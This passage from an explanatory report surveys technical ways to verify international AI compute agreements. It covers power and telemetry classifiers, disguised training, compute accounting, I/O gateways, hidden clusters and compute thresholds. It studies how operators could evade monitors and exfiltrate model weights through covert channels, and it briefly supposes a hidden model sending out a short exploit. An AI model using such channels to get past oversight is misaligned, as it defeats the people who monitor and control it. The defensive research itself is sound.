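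An outsider cannot easily confirm that denial, and verification hardware could make the suspicion worse. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block its chip unless it receives regular firmware updates, for example every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by withholding an update. If several states had to sign each update, no single government could send a harmful one, but a few states could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A device that only verifies claims and never blocks the chip avoids this problem, but it cannot be used for enforcement.

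A stronger enclosure would reduce the danger from the operator, but it would not protect against a chip built with a hidden function, and it would make that chip harder for its owner to examine.

Inspection is a more direct check against tampering by the maker. Petrie and colleagues propose that both sides review the designs and source code, then take random chips apart to confirm that they match. If the maker had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would very likely include an altered one, as with the hidden snapshots. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, which would be very hard on an H100 with 80 billion transistors. A small guarantee processor with a public design would be much easier to examine. If it controls everything that enters and leaves the AI chip beside it, the two sides can also worry less about that chip.

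Petrie and colleagues propose eventually making the parts to an internationally approved design, in separate facilities under close supervision. Alternatively, each side could build its own guarantee processor, and both processors would have to sign every report. Neither side could then forge a report alone, but the operator would have to let a device built by its rival handle its data and weights. Shared manufacturing avoids this problem but requires the two states to cooperate closely for years before they have the verification they want.

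Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that an early system, built from chips nobody had inspected during production, would not be fully trustworthy. They would use it as a temporary measure alongside physical inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and espionage. That may well be enough for a regulator checking companies in its own country. Two rival states would have more reason to rely on instruments outside the chips, such as power meters and network taps, because each side can build those for itself.

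## Telling training from other work by power and telemetry

A chip draws more power while it calculates than while it waits for data, so its power draw over time gives a rough picture of its work. Workload identification means inferring the kind of work from such signals. The verifier can measure power by clamping its own probe around a power cable, which requires no trust in the chip or its maker. The verifier can also use telemetry, the readings of power, temperature and memory use that chips already report. Telemetry is easier to collect, but it passes through software that the operator controls.

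### Why training leaves a pattern

Each training step ends with an optimiser update. During the forward and backward passes before it, the chip multiplies large tables of numbers and its power draw stays high. The update needs little arithmetic, but the chip has to fetch every weight from memory and write it back. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the current usually dips briefly during the update and that the dip consists mostly of low frequencies. The dip recurs at every step throughout training.

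Inference has no backward pass or weight update, but its prefill phase, in which the model reads a prompt, resembles the forward pass of a training step. The chip's arithmetic speed limits both. When the model writes its reply (decode), its speed depends on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Other programs, such as the climate simulation on Alps, combine calculation and data movement in different proportions.

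A single telemetry reading is often not enough to tell training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran models on an H100 in 286 ways that involved no training. In 101 of them, the number of operations the chip performed per byte fetched from memory fell within the range typical of training. The verifier therefore has to watch how the signals change over time.

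### Two kinds of test

A classifier learns from labelled recordings of training and of permitted work, then sorts new recordings into those groups. A signature check learns only from recordings of the declared work and flags anything that differs from them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes this distinction from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and compares what the verifier needs for each.

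The verifier can record the examples for a classifier on its own chips, but the classifier then has to work on the operator's chips too, and against disguises the verifier didn't think to include. A signature check requires the operator to declare everything it runs, and the verifier needs temporary access to the operator's chips to record the declared work. But the verifier needs no examples of forbidden work, and the check is harder to fool. A hidden run has to look like the particular work the operator declared, whereas to fool a classifier, it only has to look unlike training.

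### Classifiers

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses GPU telemetry to detect training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. The jobs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Once a second they read nine counters, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a stretch of telemetry, usually 30 seconds long, shows training.

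The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training work as training. Its accuracy was above 99% when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a GPU model they had left out of the examples.

They then ran five rounds in which they disguised training as other work and retrained the classifier on the disguises. After retraining on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected every case of it. For the hardest disguises that were not in its training data, it detected only 43% to 87% of cases. These lower figures matter more for a treaty, since an operator who plans to cheat won't give the verifier examples.

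An operator who controls the software could also report false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the counters are tamper-proof and the readings are signed, which would require hardware of the kind described in the previous section. Their data show why an outside meter is useful alongside the GPU's readings. On one desktop computer, they compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. In ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. Under some disguises, the gap grew to 180–230 watts because the CPU was working much harder.

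Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, around the supply cables of one H200 and took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings cover 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each during inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen, while always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. The fast sampling made little difference, since accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings.

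They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on the other three and tested it on that one. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule based on the dip from a single optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

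The inference in these recordings consists entirely of reading prompts, so the classifier had no examples of a model writing a reply. Kimpson trained classifiers by the same recipe on the same recordings and applied them to new ones. They had no trouble with replies but mislabelled prompt reading as training. A version trained with examples of the disguises mislabelled all the prompt reading. A version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but completely missed one hidden training run. Kimpson's copies were somewhat less accurate than the originals even on the original recordings, which may partly explain these errors. Still, the verifier could not have known in advance which of the two errors to expect.

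### A check against declared work

Kimpson tested a signature check on an H200 from the same host, Amodo Design, using a language model with only 168 million weights. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover three kinds of declared work (reading prompts, writing replies and idling), along with open training, disguised training and non-AI programs.

The check uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the recorded data at random and measures how many splits it takes to isolate each five-second window. Unusual windows take fewer splits and get higher scores. Kimpson built the forest from recordings of declared work, then used separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that about 5% of their windows would exceed. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold, so a single odd window doesn't trigger it.

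In recordings made during development, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference in episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes. The monitor found all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

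The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work that day. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred, and spent only 28.5 minutes writing replies. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was writing replies, but that period was so short that the true alarm rate during this work could be as high as 6.3 an hour (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The test day included no declared prompt reading.

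Kimpson also trained a classifier on the same chip, using examples of training. It found the same 188 episodes and raised three alarms in the 28.5 minutes. That is too little time to show which test gives fewer false alarms on a busy chip. The comparison with the earlier studies is uncertain too, because Kimpson did not test the disguise that had worked best against their classifiers.

The signature check depends on the quality of its reference recordings. If they leave out a kind of declared work, the monitor will usually raise alarms whenever that work runs, so the verifier will notice the gap. For example, when Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the check flagged every window of prompt reading. Recordings from a single session are also too narrow. With a reference taken from about four minutes of one run, the check flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

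Other faults in the reference, whether accidental or deliberate, give no warning. They make the monitor miss hidden training, but it raises no more alarms on declared work than a working monitor would. Kimpson therefore advises the verifier to witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and test the monitor with training that the verifier has arranged. Passing this test doesn't rule out a fault, because a faulty monitor may catch obvious training but miss a run that looks more like the declared work.

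### False alarms on 10,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable for a single chip. If each of the 10,000 GPUs in the worked example raised false alarms independently at that rate, the verifier would receive

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 alarms an hour,

or about 27,000 a day. The other error rates give even larger numbers:

| Error rate on one GPU | Result for 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Signature check, mostly idle: one alarm in 8.8 hours | 1,100 alarms an hour |
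| Signature check, writing replies: up to 6.3 alarms an hour | Up to 63,000 alarms an hour |
| Telemetry classifier: 3.06% of 30-second windows | 37,000 flagged windows an hour |

A verifier who can investigate one false alarm a day across a cluster of 10,000 chips needs a monitor with a false alarm rate of at most one per 240,000 GPU-hours, or about one per chip every 27 years. To show this with 95% confidence, the verifier would have to run the monitor for about 720,000 GPU-hours without a false alarm. That would take three days on the whole cluster, but the test would be valid only if the verifier was certain that no undeclared work ran during it.

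Looking at many chips together is more promising. The monitor was in alarm for about 0.1% of the idle time, by the upper limit of Kimpson's estimate. If that held for all 10,000 chips, about ten would be in alarm at any moment by chance. The hidden run on 1,170 chips in the earlier example would set off more than a hundred times as many alarms. The verifier could ignore scattered alarms and investigate only when hundreds of chips are in alarm at once, or when the same few chips keep raising alarms for days.

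This works only if the chips' errors are independent. A software update or a shift in what users ask for could change the signals of thousands of chips at once, and their alarms would look just like a large hidden run. The three studies can't show how often this would happen, because Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used one GPU, and Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight.

### One meter for a whole facility

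One meter on the facility's main supply would replace thousands of monitors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a test to detect training from such a meter's readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Chips that train a model together calculate at the same time, then exchange their results over the network, which takes less power. The whole cluster's power draw therefore rises and falls with each training step, about once a second in the paper's model of power draw.

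This rhythm drifts because every step must wait for the slowest chip, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a test detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with a moderate drift. They adapted a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for the strongest signal whose frequency changes only gradually from piece to piece. Training produces such a signal even when its rhythm drifts, while inference usually does not because its power draw is more irregular.

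With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second smooths out most of the rhythm, and detection falls to about a third.

A detector that makes a decision every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's results into one test, aiming for one false alarm in 1,000 days of permitted work. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but the combined test caught 87% of the runs that used it within a day. In a small experiment, a model trained under this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss. The extra compute would deter many companies, but perhaps not a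 state that badly wants a forbidden model.

The detection and false-alarm rates all come from simulated power traces. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with an existing model of data-centre power, using settings from published measurements. They simulated inference with a model they wrote themselves and have not compared with measured traces. In their simulated facility, one main job normally takes 90% of the peak power, whereas a hidden run on 1,170 of 10,000 chips would take a much smaller share.

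The search also covers only training steps that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. The declared run in the worked example falls within this range, at about 2.5 seconds per step. The Apertus run probably would not, because its chip-hours and batch size imply steps of about six seconds on 4,096 chips. The verifier could extend the search to longer steps, but would have to analyse longer pieces of the recording.

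Permitted work can cause false alarms if its power draw rises and falls like training's, as sometimes happens with large batches of inference. Equipment that smooths a facility's power draw could remove this pattern entirely. An operator might install such equipment simply to protect the electricity grid, but the verifier would still need a meter between it and the chips.

### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

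A power meter might also reveal hidden work through the total energy a chip uses, regardless of how its power draw varies over time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work this method could miss. They assumed a perfect meter and a verifier who knows that the declared work ran and which number format it used.

Checking a chip's work by its power draw is difficult because the energy used per operation varies. On an A100, a 16-bit operation was found to take between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. Suppose the operator declares work that fills 42% of the chip's peak capacity of 312 trillion operations a second. This work could draw anything from 144 to 287 watts, and the verifier has to accept the higher figure to avoid accusing an honest operator. The chip's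 power use for everything besides arithmetic is uncertain by another 41 watts. A dishonest operator might therefore have up to 184 watts for hidden work.

The cheapest extra operations in their measurements took 0.51 picojoules each. At that price, 184 watts pays for about 360 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's peak capacity. The result can exceed 1 because the capacity refers to 16-bit operations, and the chip can perform 8-bit ones twice as fast. In general, the energy budget allows a hidden share of

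β = [h(r₁ − r₀) + ΔP/F] / r₂,

where h is the declared share of the peak capacity F, r₀ and r₁ are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation, r₂ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and ΔP is the uncertainty about the remaining power. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. A declared share of 42% is the worst case for the verifier, because a smaller one gives less cover and a larger one leaves less time.

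The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that a real operator may not be able to reach. It combines the most favourable value of every quantity, and the operations that use the least energy only multiply zeros, which trains nothing. But in a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid extra work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as a run with no hidden work.

The bound would fall to 0.34 if the verifier reran the declared work to measure its energy use and knew the operator's clock speed. There is no deployable way to check the clock speed yet, and without knowing it the bound stays near 1. If the hidden work must also resemble the measured parts of a language model, the bound falls to 0.071. A tighter assumption about the chip's remaining power lowers it to 0.059.

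Even 5.9% would come to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for 10,000 H100s over a month, more than it takes to train the undeclared 20-billion-weight model in the worked example. This is only an illustration, since Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s with the chips' own energy counter and give no bound for a facility.

These results also weaken Rahman and Tajdari's argument, which is that they expect the backward pass's extra energy use to reveal training however well the operator disguises it. The extra arithmetic is unavoidable, but the energy it uses varies so much that a good deal of it can go undetected from a meter reading alone.

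### What an alarm proves

A correct alarm from a signature check shows that the chip ran undeclared work, but not that the work was training. Hidden training, open training and non-AI programs all received similar scores in Kimpson's test. The check also flagged every window of a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded each update, so the model never changed.

A classifier's alarm is more specific, because it means that the signals resemble those of training. But it doesn't show that the run produced a usable model, or how large the run was, and size matters if a treaty permits small runs. An alarm from the facility meter shows only that the power draw has a rhythm like training's. None of these alarms shows what data the operator used or what the resulting model can do.

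An alarm may also have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the declaration or an unplanned change of work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation. An alarm from a single chip gives the verifier a place and a time to investigate, and therefore a small part of the declared work to recompute.

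## Showing that no undeclared work was run

An alarm from a power meter gives a verifier reason to suspect undeclared work. Many agreements would also need assurance that a cluster did no undeclared work, which is much harder to provide. An operator can show that a run produced a particular model using evidence about that run alone, but even a flawless proof can't rule out a second run. To do that, the operator has to account for what all 10,000 chips in the worked example did all month, because any gap in that account could hide another run.

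### Balancing the account

Compute accounting treats a cluster's capacity as a budget:

capacity = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder.

Every term is in FLOP, so idle time counts as the FLOP the chips could have performed in that time. The cluster in the worked example can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a month. Suppose the verifier confirms declared work and idle time that add up to 95% of this. The remaining 5% is 5 × 10²³ FLOP a month, which is more than it took to train GPT-3. Over a year it adds up to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly enough to train Apertus.

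A remainder shows how large a run the operator could have hidden. Much of it may just be measurement error, so it doesn't show that the operator hid anything.

Even getting the remainder down to 5% would be difficult. The capacity figure assumes 40% utilisation, so 5% of it is two percentage points of utilisation, less than the five-point range that the Llama 3 team reported. Power meters can't achieve this on their own, since even the tightest bound from Kimpson and colleagues allowed about three times that much hidden work.

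The operator can also overstate how long the declared work takes. It could declare a slow version of its training program, run a faster one, and use the time saved for undeclared work. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate the best utilisation a cluster could reach on a given workload, and the power it would draw, from the cluster's specifications.

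Several measures would shrink the remainder. The verifier could time a few declared steps on the same type of chip and compare the times with the operator's claims. The operator could switch off unused chips so they can't do hidden work. The two sides could also balance the account separately for each server and each hour. That would expose a hidden run that takes over some of the chips, but might miss one that takes a small share of all of them.

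### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues place compute accounting in a wider framework based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They divide verification into four tasks. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that models and their outputs came from the declared computation, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, the verifier must account for the use of every known data centre, and establish that nobody has a hidden one or a large, scattered collection of chips.

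They then propose six layers of evidence for these tasks:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own work | Neither side may trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
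| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate the total work, and trusted chips check that the declared work is real and adds up to it | Several technical problems are unsolved, and the checks probably need separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | People may lie without getting caught |
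| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other parties find it hard to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent and argue that any one of them, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. If each layer had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would together have a 98% chance. But some of the layers could fail for the same reason. Whistleblowing, interviews and informants all need someone who knows about the hidden run to reveal it, so a small, loyal team could defeat all three.

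The layers also differ in how soon a verifier could use them. Those that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. For example, nobody has a proven way to show that the traffic between a cluster's chips came only from the declared workload. The verifier would also need tests for code and data that an operator designed to fool partial recomputation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, judging that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built devices in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

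### Recording everything that leaves the cluster

A verifier who can't see everything inside a cluster could instead check what comes out of it. A secretly trained model is of little use to the operator until its weights or outputs leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Naci Cankaya and four colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a gateway that would record all data entering or leaving a data centre.

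The gateway hashes the contents of the traffic in both directions and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator must then produce the matching data and show, on a separate secure cluster, that declared work generated it.

The two sides don't have to trust the same processor. The optical fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier runs through a splitter, a simple glass component that sends a copy of the light to the operator. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the fibre carried nothing else.

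The operator could also try to hide messages in the technical details of a connection. For example, choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway therefore overwrites such details with random numbers. So that neither side controls these numbers, each side commits to a value, both reveal their values, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the operator can't easily send signals through their timing.

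The operator also needs protection, because a hash of very little data can reveal that data. If each hash covered a single token of a model's reply, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Hashing 100 packets together removes this risk.

Storing the traffic looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 GPUs serving users at full speed would have to keep at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for this would cost around €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

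Nobody has built the gateway yet. The team's Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Most of the parts already exist, and the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months.

The largest leak identified is in the model's replies. Exact replay would close it, but if the replay tolerates small differences, the operator can choose among several replies that would all pass, and encode about 0.1 bits per token in the choice. At 2,000 tokens a second each, 200,000 GPUs could send out 40 megabits per second this way, or a terabyte in less than three days. At the same rates, the 10,000 GPUs in the worked example could send out the undeclared 20-billion-weight model, which takes up 40 gigabytes at two bytes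 per weight, in just under two days. These are worst-case figures, since every GPU would have to be serving users at full speed and the operator would have to control every reply.

Short messages are harder to stop. An operator that fakes hardware failures could send about a kilobit a day from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That is far too slow to send a model's weights, but a hidden model might find a software flaw that takes only a few kilobytes to describe. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't block every bit, and say the verifier also needs checks on how the chips were used.

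The gateway is only part of a solution. It doesn't replay any work or check whether the work was allowed, and someone must still guard the building against hidden radio links and extra cables. The design focuses on clusters that serve users. A cluster that only trains would send out much less, mainly finished weights, but the verifier would have to recompute parts of the training to confirm where those weights came from.

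### A complete system on paper

In June 2026 Cankaya proposed a larger system built around such taps in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team. The system is meant for two rival states that want to monitor existing data centres within weeks or months of an agreement. Cankaya expects the states to accept it only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

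The taps hash the traffic as the gateway does, and the operator lists which hashes belong to each job. The verifier can pick hashes at random at any later time. The operator then takes the matching data into a sealed, air-gapped room where both sides' machines, and preferably a third party's, recompute the work and check whether it followed the rules. The machines release a result only if they agree.

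An operator that can't produce data to match a hash fails the check outright. If the recomputed result differs from the original or between machines, the two sides have to investigate. Because the operator keeps the records, the verifier can also examine old work with newer software, so a cheating operator would have to evade detection methods that don't exist yet.

Cankaya doesn't try to make every violation impossible. Like Shavit, he assumes an operator that wants to appear compliant, and he expects it to hold back if

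chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

This makes random sampling useful, since one confirmed violation may be enough to bring the full penalty. However, sampling the recorded traffic shows only whether the records are true, so it would miss a second run that never sent anything past a tap.

The taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips for inference, but they might have to surround the whole cluster for training, because the chips exchange so much data at every step. A hidden run inside that boundary could go unrecorded until the operator tried to move its results out. Cankaya suggests two additional checks that could find or disrupt such a run.

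The first method is memory wiping, in which the verifier fills the chips' memory, and preferably the attached drives too, with random data that the operator can't compress. The verifier then requests random pieces of the data and times the answers. If the machine still holds all the data, it has no room for anything else. Reading from the machine's own memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two, so a slow answer suggests the data are stored elsewhere. After a wipe, the operator would have to bring the hidden model's weights back past a tap or recover them from storage the wipe had missed. Cankaya estimates that a wipe takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for the drives.

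The second check is resource accounting. The verifier simulates how much memory and computing power the declared work should have occupied, then compares this with what the cluster produced. This check would measure the unexplained remainder directly, but it is the least developed part of the proposal. Cankaya describes it in two short paragraphs and refers to other researchers' work that had not yet appeared.

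The rest of the system also combines existing technology with parts that nobody has built:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telecoms companies use commercial taps to record traffic | A version that two rival states could both rely on |
| Removing hidden messages from traffic | Researchers at Rice University built a programmable switch that does this | A fixed circuit that is harder to tamper with |
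| Exact replay | Cankaya demonstrated it for inference with a model of 4 billion weights | An efficient version, and a demonstration for large training runs |
| Air-gapped room | Arms-control researchers built similar systems for checking nuclear warheads | A room that can recompute AI work |
| Memory wiping | Amodo Design has run early experiments | Proof that timing can tell one server's memory from another's |
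| Resource accounting | Other researchers have work in progress | A published method |

*If you can't trust, then verify*, an account of the proposal for general readers, adds at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work.

### Objections to the proposal

Commenters on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raised several objections besides the dispute over exact replay. One is that the AI programs that would judge whether the recomputed work broke any rules will sometimes accuse honest operators. As with mismatches in exact replay, a verifier that gets used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss real violations too.

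Cankaya recognises this problem and proposes testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical, but he doesn't say how the two sides should decide whether an alarm came from a fault or from cheating. The problem would be smaller for a rule that a program can check exactly, such as a list of permitted models, than for a ban on certain uses.

One reader thinks the approach is too ambitious for now. He would start with the telemetry that cloud companies already collect, use it to flag possible training, and send inspectors when something looks suspicious. This would be cheaper and could begin sooner. In the paper, Cankaya argues that coarse measures, such as total FLOP or the share of compute used for training, give too little information to enforce detailed rules. The two positions are compatible if the first agreement has simple rules. A ban on large training runs might start with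 telemetry and inspections, but a rule about what users may do with a model needs much more detailed records.

Another reader asked whether the system would rule out training spread over several data centres, since the links between them would be hard to secure and carry enormous amounts of data. Cankaya replied that larger clusters will probably make such training unnecessary. If it continued, the verifier could record random samples from the links without telling the operator which link it was watching. The record would have gaps, but an operator couldn't easily plan around them.

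A further objection is that none of this works if the operator has data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called the problem very important, but left it outside the proposal because he thinks its solutions are more political than technical.

### Clusters the verifier doesn't know about

No tap, meter or replay at a declared site can detect a cluster somewhere else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI chips into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that the proposals focused mostly on monitored sites.

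New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site. If this worked, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

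That search would be difficult. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps data on AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The facilities it had located held only 15% of the total. Many of the other 4.5 million chips probably belong to owners that a more thorough search could identify, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

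Satellites can find large sites mainly by their cooling equipment:

| Size of site | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

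In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to spot in electricity records, because a 0.1-megawatt site uses about as much power as a medium-sized business. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier can find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. If the operator is hiding them, the verifier can't rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

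A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, the size used in the worked example, could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, 20 times the 5% remainder at a declared cluster of the same size. A hidden site with only 1,000 H100s would look much like any other commercial building, but at 40% utilisation it could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten months.

Worldwide, though, the two gaps are similar in size. If operators declared all 15.7 million chips with known owners and 5% of their capacity remained unexplained, the unexplained capacity would equal the output of about 785,000 chips, compared with the roughly one million that are missing. Better accounting at declared sites would therefore still be worthwhile, but verifiers would also need chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only these can lead them to undeclared sites.

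## Whether a compute limit can hold as algorithms improve

A verifier that found every cluster and accounted for all of its compute would know how much compute went into each model. A treaty that relies on this number alone has to assume that models trained with less compute than some limit are safe. But developers need less compute every year to reach a given capability, because algorithms are becoming more efficient. A limit that blocks a dangerous model today may therefore allow an equally dangerous one in a year or two.

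### How compute became the measure

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using training compute to decide which models regulators should examine. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or they fail. Developers can estimate the compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute is expensive, so a threshold also spares small developers from scrutiny. The threshold is hard to evade because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model.

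Two governments were already using such thresholds. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

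In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She pointed out that neither policy explained its choice of number, and that researchers were poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also showed that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These examples are weaker evidence against the thresholds than they seem, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. Most of them also compare a newer model with an older one, so they mainly show that training methods improved.

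Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds. They want regulators to use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to test, and they agree that it's too crude to decide what a developer may do with a model. A treaty that bans training above a compute limit would rely on compute far more heavily. If a filter misses a model, a regulator may still notice it by other means, but a treaty would allow any model trained below its limit.

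### What a limit assumes

Call the limit T. A treaty that relies on T alone needs all of these premises to be true:

1. No model has the dangerous capability unless its training took more than T.
2. The verifier can count that compute.
3. T remains low enough for as long as the treaty lasts.
4. No other use of compute can make up for a smaller amount of training.
5. The verifier can add up training that an operator splits between clusters or spreads over several runs.

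Capability correlates with compute, but this doesn't establish that the dangerous capability requires more than T, and a single model that has it with T or less would defeat the limit. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and would leave these partly to other laws. For general-purpose models, negotiators could set T at the amount of compute used to train the strongest models that testers have found safe. That would be reasonable on the day the treaty begins, though it would depend on how good the tests were.

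A compute limit assumes that compute can be counted, and better verification helps most with this assumption. An estimate from the number of chips and days is uncertain by a factor of two or three, and Hooker adds that vague definitions of FLOP leave room for manipulation. But errors of this size matter less than how long ago the limit was set. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an error of a factor of two is equivalent to about eight months of progress. A hidden cluster is a worse problem because none of its compute is counted.

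### How fast the cost of a capability falls

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by about two-thirds each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate comes from fitting a scaling law that allowed for progress over time to more than 200 test results for language models from that period. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text.

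Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

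The result depends heavily on k. With the first two Llama generations alone, the factor would be 5 or 4, but with Llama 3.1 it would be 20. The researchers don't know why that family differs. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. They also had to assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones.

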